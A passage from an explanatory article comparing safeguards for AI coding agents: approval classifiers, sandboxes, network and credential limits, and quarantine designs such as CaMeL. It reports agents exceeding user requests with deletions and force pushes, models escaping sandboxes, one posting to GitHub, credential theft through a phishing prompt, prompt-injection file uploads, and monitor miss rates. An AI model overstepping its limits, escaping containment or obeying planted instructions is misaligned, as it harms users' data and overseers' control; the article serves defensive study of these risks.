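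| Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass looks only at actions the filter flagged. It can clear a false alarm, but it can't catch anything the filter let through, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. In this test it cleared about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms, but it also released roughly five of the 52 overeager actions the filter had caught.

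The 17% has the wide margin of error described earlier, roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs, though Anthropic doesn't explain the figure.

Whether the second pass is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. The table below extends the earlier example, in which an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and a few dangerous ones. It applies the miss rates from the 52 real actions.

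| Dangerous calls | Filter alone: dangerous / harmless blocked | Both passes: dangerous / harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 850 | 0.8 / 40 |
| 10 | 9 / 850 | 8 / 40 |
| 100 | 93 / 850 | 83 / 40 |

If 10 of the calls are dangerous, the second pass lets about one more of them through but prevents 810 wrongful refusals. That seems a good trade for routine coding, because a filter that blocked one harmless call in twelve would push many users back to bypass mode, where no classifier runs. The trade looks worse for an agent with access to a production database, where one extra miss could be worse than hundreds of retries.

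The figures in the middle row are also much less certain than they look. If the true miss rate were 9%, the two passes would let through about one of the 10 dangerous calls, and at 30% they would let through three.

As in the earlier example, most refusals are mistakes unless dangerous calls are fairly common. With both passes, about 2% of refusals are correct in the top row of the table and 67% in the bottom row. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an approver has prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". A classifier that made only mistakes could produce the same figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

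### Most misses are about consent

When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

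An independent test suggests that the problem is widespread. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) recorded the approval decisions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on infrastructure tasks and prompt injection tests. The three products' approvers allowed 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

Those rates are far higher than Anthropic's 17%, but the tests counted different things, because Anthropic's sample included only actions that somebody had objected to. An action can exceed a user's request without being harmful enough to draw an objection, and both companies tell their approvers to concentrate on serious damage. The study still shows that these approvers are poor at enforcing limits that the user never stated.

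The approvers did much better when the user spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. The researchers added explicit rules and retested the approvers on 132 out-of-scope actions. The miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the approvers also blocked fewer authorised actions. Stricter approvers would normally block more authorised actions, so the improvement probably came from better information.

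The explicit rules also helped the agents. When the researchers reran the full tasks with these rules, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action. Adding a sentence such as "delete only local branches" may therefore help a developer more than using a better approver, because the agent reads it before choosing what to do.

### How Codex Auto-review works

OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026. When a Codex agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent, the reviewer, instead of to the user.

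The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* handles requests such as blocked network connections, edits outside the chosen folder, shell commands that need extra permissions and visits to a new website. It doesn't check actions the sandbox already permits. In the leap-year task, the agent could edit the parser and run the tests without review, but would need approval to fetch the documentation because the sandbox blocks network access by default.

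The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says this is rare.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say they gave this job to a separate agent because the main agent is meant to finish the task, which can lead it to treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. The April version of the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, stronger models were better at both spotting risk and identifying what the user wanted.

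As in auto mode, a refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Codex stops the turn after 3 refusals in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve the exact action that was refused for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, but can refuse again if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

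### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues break down what happened to the 10,000 actions in their internal snapshot:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused | 7 |
| Agent found a safer way after a refusal | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

In this snapshot, the agent contacted the user 3 times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI puts the general reduction at roughly 200-fold.

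The snapshot shows how much convenience users gain but very little about safety. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 713 approved actions should have been refused, or whether the 7 refusals were right. It also tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because users with approval fatigue may have approved some requests that the reviewer was right to refuse.

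OpenAI's own traffic contained too few truly dangerous requests to test the reviewer, so the company also used artificial ones. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved stealing secrets, uploading to outside services or running an attacker's code.

The 99.3% figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering as attacks. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but it means the result depends partly on OpenAI's own view of what is serious. OpenAI also doesn't publish the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

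On a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1%. The test counted a success if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in a task. This is an easier standard than refusing the harmful action itself, because mistakenly refusing a harmless step would also count.

OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Its testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have refused. The company also doesn't present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

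### Why the two companies' figures don't compare

OpenAI tested its approver on cases written for the purpose, while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions in which an agent had gone too far. Their miss rates for overeager actions, 9.7% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic, therefore don't show that Codex has the better approver. Anthropic's own results show how much the source of the cases matters, because its classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions and only 5.7% of the synthetic data thefts.

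OpenAI's and Anthropic's false alarm figures have different denominators. OpenAI's reviewer refused about 1% of the requests it received in the snapshot, but only 0.07% of all the agent's actions, because the sandbox handled 93% of actions before they reached the reviewer. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those calls would have skipped the classifier in normal use.

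| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Tool outputs | Removed | Included |
| Agent's visible comments | Removed | Included |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

A miss also has different consequences in each product. Codex's sandbox limits what an unreviewed action can reach, but an agent can still delete the user's work inside the folder it can edit, without the reviewer checking the command. Claude Code's auto mode can catch that deletion, but it doesn't require a sandbox, so if the classifier makes a mistake, there may be nothing else to contain the damage. Users can turn on the sandbox alongside auto mode.

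It's harder to say which company is right about tool outputs. OpenAI's reviewer sees them, so it can find out where a job ID came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. Seeing them also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic found that its own classifier did better without the outputs, but neither company has published a test that changes only this part of the other's design. Trajectory Labs ran both products through the same prompt injection scenarios, which is a fairer comparison but covers only that threat.

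### Running a command before judging it

Both products judge a command mainly by its text and the conversation around it, which isn't always enough. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes, so the same command might remove only the build folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

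Wu and colleagues built an approver called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, then runs the command in that environment and records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which network connections it attempted. It condenses this record into a short report, which a language model compares with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

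Caper was tested on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary development requests in which the obvious approach causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a false alarm.

The fairest comparison is the one inside Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept everything else the same:

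| | Auto mode's classifier | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | 7.8% | 40.2% |
| Safe twins blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Caper did even better on SABER in Wu and colleagues' own harness, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm. On YoloFS-Ext, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm, and Caper blocked only one of the 102 safe counterparts.

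Claude Code customers should not expect the same 62.7% harm rate. Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model behind both approvers, so they tested no Claude model. They also designed YoloFS-Ext around harm that the text of a command doesn't reveal, which is what Caper is designed to catch. The smaller gain on SABER is probably a better guide to what Caper would add in more varied work.

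Wu and colleagues also tested the same model without the report of what each command had done, and it kept harm fairly low only by blocking many harmless commands. Given the full conversation, it had a harm rate of 17.6% on YoloFS-Ext and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it was asked to predict what each command would do from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm was 7.8%.

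Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a decision, about the same as the model without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each approved command. The average task cost $0.019 instead of $0.017. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who had adapted to Caper, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against one.

Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside its isolated environment, so Wu and colleagues turn off network access while the command runs. As a result, Caper can't observe what an action does to a remote server. For example, if the agent that tried to delete old branches from a shared server were run under Caper, the command would fail to connect, and the report would show only the attempt. The approver would then have to decide from the command and the user's vague request to "clean up old branches", which is little more information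 than the classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI have.

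## Sandboxes and limits on files, networks and credentials

An approver has to predict what a command will do and decide whether the user wants it. A sandbox does not have to do either, because a command that tries to go beyond the sandbox's limits fails, whatever prompted it. In the `make clean` example, an approver that reads only the command may guess wrong about what it deletes, but a sandbox that confines changes to the project folder still protects everything outside that folder.

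A sandbox doesn't give the files inside the folder this protection, because it can't distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. It also blocks harmless actions that cross its limits. For example, Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox.

Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into how likely the agent is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. In its view, better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as people give agents more access. A sandbox limits the damage. It has to work even when there is no attacker, because Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused a pre-release model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*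 (2026).

### Limits on files

Suppose the developer with the leap-year bug turns on Claude Code's sandbox. The agent's shell commands can now write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the developer has added. If a test script tries to change a file anywhere else, the operating system blocks the change. Every program a command starts inherits the same limits, so the agent can't get around them by having one script run another.

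The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users must name the ones they want to protect or turn on a setting that blocks reads from their home directory and similar places. Until they do, the network limits are the main safeguard against a command sending a stored password to a stranger.

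Some files inside the project folder need protection too. Claude Code loads settings from there, and a command that edited them could give itself more permissions. The sandbox blocks changes to those settings, to scripts that the version control program git runs automatically, and to several other files that programs load on startup. Allow rules can't override this protection. A user can remove it only by turning off the file limits altogether, which a project's own settings can't do.

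### Limits on network access

Egress control limits where code inside a sandbox can send data. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested domain against lists of allowed and blocked domains.

The list of allowed sites starts empty. If the agent runs a command that installs a library, the connection pauses until the user decides whether to allow the site that hosts it. In auto mode, the agent instead names the sites the command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. The classifier's approval lasts only until that command finishes. An organisation can also set a strict list, and the proxy then refuses every other site without asking anyone.

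File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access.

The proxy can identify the site a command asked for, but by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what the command sends. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make data theft possible, and that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is really connecting. Organisations that need a stronger guarantee can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

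### How much of the agent is inside

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file editor and web-fetching tool run outside it under the permission rules, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit which pages the agent can fetch. Connectors to other services that run on the developer's machine are outside it as well, with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes several larger boundaries that enclose the whole agent:

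| Type | What runs inside | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in command sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Other tools stay outside |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | The user must list the folders and sites it needs |
| Container | The full development environment | Requires container software and more setup |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system | The most setup |
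| Cloud session | A full operating system on Anthropic's servers | The work happens on someone else's computer |

A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. The sandbox runtime and an ordinary container share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the host.

Anthropic says the command sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work. For bypass mode, it recommends running the whole agent process inside an isolated environment, which can be a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. None of these keeps code private from the model's provider, because the agent still sends the developer's prompts and the files it reads to the model.

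Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default and works on Windows only through Microsoft's Linux layer. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user or an administrator has set it to stop instead.

When a command fails inside a working sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside. The user decides in Manual mode, the classifier decides in auto mode, and the command runs without approval in bypass mode. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the second attempt without a prompt, so a user who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command may also have allowed it to run outside the sandbox. Unless an administrator disables these retries, the sandbox still depends partly on the approvals it was meant to replace and is subject to the same approval fatigue.

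### Keeping credentials outside

Credentials are safest where the agent can't read them, because no command inside the sandbox can leak a password that never enters it. However, agents often need credentials for legitimate work, such as downloading private code.

Claude Code offers a partial solution called masking. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real credential. When the command sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. The request works as usual, but the agent never holds the secret, so it can't copy it into a log or a public comment. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is still an experimental feature. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so tools that need the file stop working.

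In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token. The agent gets a more limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks each git request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the session's branch, and then attaches the real token.

This check could have helped with the agent that tried to delete old branches from a shared server. An ordinary sandbox with access to the server and a valid credential would have let that command through. A proxy that accepts changes to only one branch should refuse it without needing to interpret "clean up old branches".

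Masking alone wouldn't have stopped the deletion, because it prevents an agent from stealing a credential but not from misusing it. The approved site still receives a valid request, so the credential's permissions matter as much as where it is stored.

### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic built different boundaries for three products: the code tool in its claude.ai chatbot, Claude Code, and the local version of Cowork.

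| | claude.ai code tool | Claude Code with its sandbox | Cowork on a local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the boundary encloses | Code and files in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Shell commands on the developer's machine | Code and shell commands in a separate operating system on the user's machine |
| What the user must judge | No shell commands | Requests to leave the sandbox or reach a new site | Which folders and connectors to share |
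| Damage that remains possible | Loss or misuse of data in the session, and of data that connectors can reach | Damage to project files, and leaks of readable data through allowed sites | Damage to shared folders, and leaks through allowed sites or connectors |

The claude.ai container disappears when the session ends, and code running in it can't reach the user's computer. It runs on gVisor, a program that sits between the container and the server's kernel. Anthropic's main concern with this design was protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate. The drawback is that the agent can't work directly on a project stored on a developer's laptop.

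Claude Code has to work on that laptop, so Anthropic uses the operating system's controls to restrict individual commands. In Anthropic's internal use, this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic published that figure in 2025, when Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands. The sandbox removes fewer prompts for someone who already uses auto mode, because they see fewer to begin with.

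The 84% reduction in interruptions measures convenience, and a sandbox with badly chosen limits could reduce them just as much. Anthropic calls the reduction safe but gives no figures on how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or let through. The safety argument rests on the limits, which still apply when nobody is paying attention.

Cowork's users decide which folders to share instead of judging shell commands. The virtual machine can access only those folders and Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option suits someone who wants help editing documents but can't risk losing them.

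At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. This was the strictest design, but Cowork stopped working entirely if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. But the new design is less strict. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent's file tools and web fetching now run directly on the user's device, where they depend on permission checks in the application.

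By October 2026, Anthropic had made cloud sessions the default for Cowork and kept local sessions for existing desktop deployments. Each cloud session runs in its own temporary sandbox with credentials that expire within hours, and by default it can't reach a company's private network. It can open files on the user's computer through the desktop app, but only in folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes an exception to the cloud default in Claude for Government, where Cowork's shell commands always run in the local virtual machine.

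### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes some of the settings that OpenAI applies to Codex inside the company. Administrators allow only two sandbox modes, a read-only mode and one that also lets the agent write to a chosen workspace. This rules out Full Access mode, which some OpenAI employees had used to avoid permission prompts.

The sample settings also let Codex write to each employee's whole development folder. This means fewer approval prompts for people who work on several projects at once, but Codex could then mistakenly delete files in one project while working on another. Anthropic's default allows writing only in the folder the agent is working in.

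OpenAI sorts network destinations into three groups. Codex can contact expected sites, such as OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, without approval. The sample settings block pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. Any other site needs approval, and OpenAI uses Auto-review to handle many requests to cross the sandbox's boundary.

Codex's web tool can fetch pages only from OpenAI's cache. In the leap-year task, the agent could read a cached copy of the library's documentation without contacting the library's website. This removes one way of sending data to an outside server. A cached page can still contain planted instructions, though, and keeping them away from the agent requires other controls.

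OpenAI keeps login credentials in the operating system's secure storage and ties each login to the company's own ChatGPT workspace. It also lets some commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view pull requests or inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. These commands only read data, which is less dangerous than changing it, but they can still expose the agent to other people's text, and server logs sometimes contain secrets.

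OpenAI's most useful setting for a large organisation may be its requirements file. Users can't override the rules in it, so a hurried developer can't remove the sandbox. Anthropic offers similar administrator controls, but a company has to combine several of them. If the company only turns the sandbox on, developers can still exempt certain commands or give the agent access to more folders, and the agent can still ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

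OpenAI gives no figures on how often these settings have prevented harm or blocked legitimate work, so the settings are better evidence of what a developer of coding agents considers sensible than of how well the limits work.

### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has described several cases in which its boundaries failed or had unexpected drawbacks. The three flaws in Claude Code allowed a project's code to run at startup, before the user had agreed to trust the project. A sandbox around the agent's later commands couldn't help, because Claude Code itself ran the code when it read the project's settings. Anthropic now delays that step until the user agrees, and advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

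Another failure involved egress control in Cowork. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which software uses to communicate with Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved destination.

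The mistake was overlooking that allowing a domain for one purpose also allows everything else the service can do. The address that provides Claude's replies also accepts file uploads, including uploads to accounts that don't belong to the user. Anthropic now calls each entry on an allowlist a "capability grant".

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. This was fairly easy for Anthropic because it runs the service and knows which token is legitimate. A company that lets an agent reach GitHub or a cloud storage service needs a proxy that can parse that service's requests, or credentials that permit very little. OpenAI's sample settings allow every address under openai.com, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether another control limits what Codex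 can do there.

In a controlled internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt included an instruction, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs. Because every run used the same prompt, the result shows that this attack was reliable, but not how often phishing works in general.

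Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in this situation, because the instruction came from the user and there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. That may underestimate classifiers. Auto mode, released the following month, now has a rule against sending out private data, and a user's request can't override it, so its classifier might block the same command. Anthropic's account of the exercise includes no result with that rule in place.

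Claude Code's default sandbox might not have stopped the leak either. It lets commands read credential files, and in Manual mode the decision to allow an unfamiliar destination falls to the user, whom the attacker has already fooled. Blocking access to the credential files would have prevented the leak. A strict list of allowed sites would also have worked, because the user couldn't have approved the attacker's address. Staff later shared the prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

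Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine to protect the employee's computer. The company's security software can't inspect that virtual machine, so it can't detect suspicious programs or files there. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. Cloud sessions don't solve the problem, because they run entirely outside the company's devices.

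Anthropic learned from its failures to be wary of security components it built itself, because its custom proxy failed while the long-established software underneath held up. A later incident weakens the case for established software. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI got the agent out of Cowork's local virtual machine, partly because of a flaw in a standard component, and reached files across the host Mac. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, though running Cowork in the cloud avoids the problem. Established software is still a sensible choice, but it needs regular security updates, and the risk is limited to the shared folder only while the virtual machine contains the agent.

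### Files that trusted programs use later

A sandbox limits the agent's processes while they run, but not the other programs that later open the files the agent leaves behind. After the agent finishes a task, the developer might open the project in a code editor or run the tests in an ordinary terminal. Those programs have the developer's full access, and some treat files in the project as instructions. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that most of the boundary failures they found in four coding agents depended on a trusted program outside the sandbox using something the agent had written.

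Claude Code's ban on changes to certain settings and startup files reduces this risk. But the ban protects only the files its designers thought of, and it can't cover the source code, because changing source code is the agent's job. Anthropic advises users of its sandbox runtime to review writable folders after an unattended run.

Developers can also keep the agent's work isolated for longer. If they run the tests and the editor's tools in the agent's container, a harmful file can reach less when one of those programs uses it. In a cloud session, the changed files stay off the developer's machine until someone downloads them, which leaves time to inspect them first.

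## Quarantine of untrusted text and unapproved output

An agent in a sandbox still reads untrusted text and produces changes that other people will use. Input quarantine keeps untrusted text away from any model that can take actions. Output quarantine holds the agent's requested changes until a separate process has checked them, so it can help even after a planted instruction has misled the agent.

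### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to show VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model processes that instruction,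 and it can't delete anything.

Quarantine works only if the quarantined model's text stays out of the privileged model's prompt, because a summary could repeat a planted instruction. Willison allows an exception for answers from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "feature request", because the controller can check them against the list.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo the protection. It also doesn't protect a user who pastes hostile text into their own request.

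### CaMeL: a fixed plan with labelled data

The two-model pattern is also vulnerable because the quarantined model, though it can't call a tool, can return a bad value that the plan then uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which planted text causes a user's private notes to be included in a reply that the plan sends.

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

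1. A planning model sees only the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, asks a quarantined model for Bob's address and sends a reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The address gets the email's label because it came from the email.
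4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks its rule for outgoing mail. If the user already trusts the address, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user.

Planted text in the email can't add a step, because the planning model finishes the program before the email is opened. The text could still change the address, so the interpreter checks the label before sending.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each label records where a value came from and who may read it. This technique is called information-flow control. Confidentiality labels keep private data from people who shouldn't see it, and integrity labels keep untrusted data from controlling sensitive actions. Unlike an injection detector, the interpreter doesn't have to recognise a planted instruction.

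Somebody still has to write and maintain the rules, and every unfamiliar address can produce another permission prompt. Labels can also miss information. If a program takes a different branch depending on a secret, its next action can reveal the secret even if the program never copies it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can miss such cases and notes that CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to track branches too.

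### The cost of planning before reading

CaMeL's early results suggested that this protection only slightly reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

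Later tests found much larger losses in usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduces 60 tasks that all do, a third of them about managing GitHub repositories, and reports that agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences of various kinds on five models and found that most either made the agent much less useful or failed to keep it secure.

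Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the cost of the labels separately from the cost of the plan. SPA also writes a complete plan before it reads anything. On AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model, it gave these results:

| | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% (4 of 949) |
| Fixed plan and labels | 29.0% | 0% |

Enforcing the labels stopped the last four attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks, mostly because SPA rejected plans that used untrusted data in a sensitive action. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying the amount on an invoice. The labels may be more useful than this result shows, because AgentDojo mainly tests planted instructions rather than false values.

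Planning first is difficult for coding agents. In the leap-year task, the agent can't know which line to change until it has read the parser and the failing test. A planner that sees only the request could write a program that runs the tests, gets a fix from a quarantined model and applies it. But then the model that read the stranger's bug report also writes the code, so the fixed plan would protect the user's email and credentials but not the code.

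A planner can try to prepare for everything the agent might find, but the plans become long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a desktop computer, where the average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) suggests that the drawback will probably shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning should help with long plans, but a planner still can't see what a file contains before anyone has opened it.

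### Taint tracking

Taint tracking lets an agent plan as it goes, but tightens the rules once the agent has read untrusted content. At the start of the leap-year task, for example, the harness might let the agent push code without asking. When the agent opens the public bug report, the harness marks the session as tainted and requires approval for every later push.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as a tool call that may bring in an attacker's data, and a sink as one that could do damage if that data influenced it. Fetching a web page is a source, and running a shell command is a sink.

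Marking the whole session as untrusted is simple, because the harness doesn't have to trace which sentence influenced which action. It's also crude, because most coding agents read something untrusted within minutes, and the stricter rules would then apply to nearly all their work.

Tracking each piece of text separately would be more precise, but paraphrasing by models makes this harder. *Ghost in the Agent* includes a test set of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In some scenarios, the untrusted text changes form over several steps, influences a decision without being copied, or reappears in a later session. A tracker that only matches words would miss many of these cases.

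### A comparison of defences

Aljumaily and colleagues compared several kinds of defence on the same 13 tasks. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made 156 attacks on each combination of model and defence. One defence was a task-bound monitor, an ordinary program that allows only the actions the user's task needs. The table shows how often the attacker's goal was reached:

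| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Marked untrusted text and an injection detector | 10% | 0% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% |

With the monitor in place, the two models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases. The monitor blocked nearly all of these attempts, so the protection came from the monitor rather than the models' resistance. The detector did better than the monitor on the larger model, but these attacks were not designed to get past the defences.

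Every attack that got past the monitor was on the same task, in which the planted text made the model write a false status report. The monitor couldn't stop these attacks because the user had asked for a status report. On the larger model, 12 of them succeeded, which would be every attempt at that task if the attacks were spread evenly across tasks.

False information can cause an agent to make errors even if it contains no instruction. A web page could state the leap-year rule incorrectly, and an agent that believed it would write a faulty parser. Labels can record that the rule came from the web, but blocking every edit that a web page has influenced would make the agent nearly useless. A good test or a knowledgeable reviewer is more likely to catch the error.

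Aljumaily and colleagues tested taint tracking only in a simulation, with a simulated human reviewer and a model that always obeys the attacker. With the monitor alone, the attacker had some success in 23.1% of episodes, and the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10. When the reviewer also had to approve even minor changes in tainted sessions, these figures fell to 8.7% and 0.26. The reviewer received 0.57 requests per harmless task.

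That improvement is probably overstated. The simulated reviewer catches 90% of bad requests before fatigue sets in, a much higher share than people caught with ordinary prompts in the three approval studies. If real reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, most of the benefit would disappear.

The simulation is more convincing about repeated requests. Without the monitor, an attacker who kept asking got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who consistently catches 90% of bad requests has an 88% chance of approving at least one if the attacker sends 20. When the researchers automatically denied every request after the first in an episode, severe actions fell to 17.3% of episodes.

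### Separate permissions for helper agents

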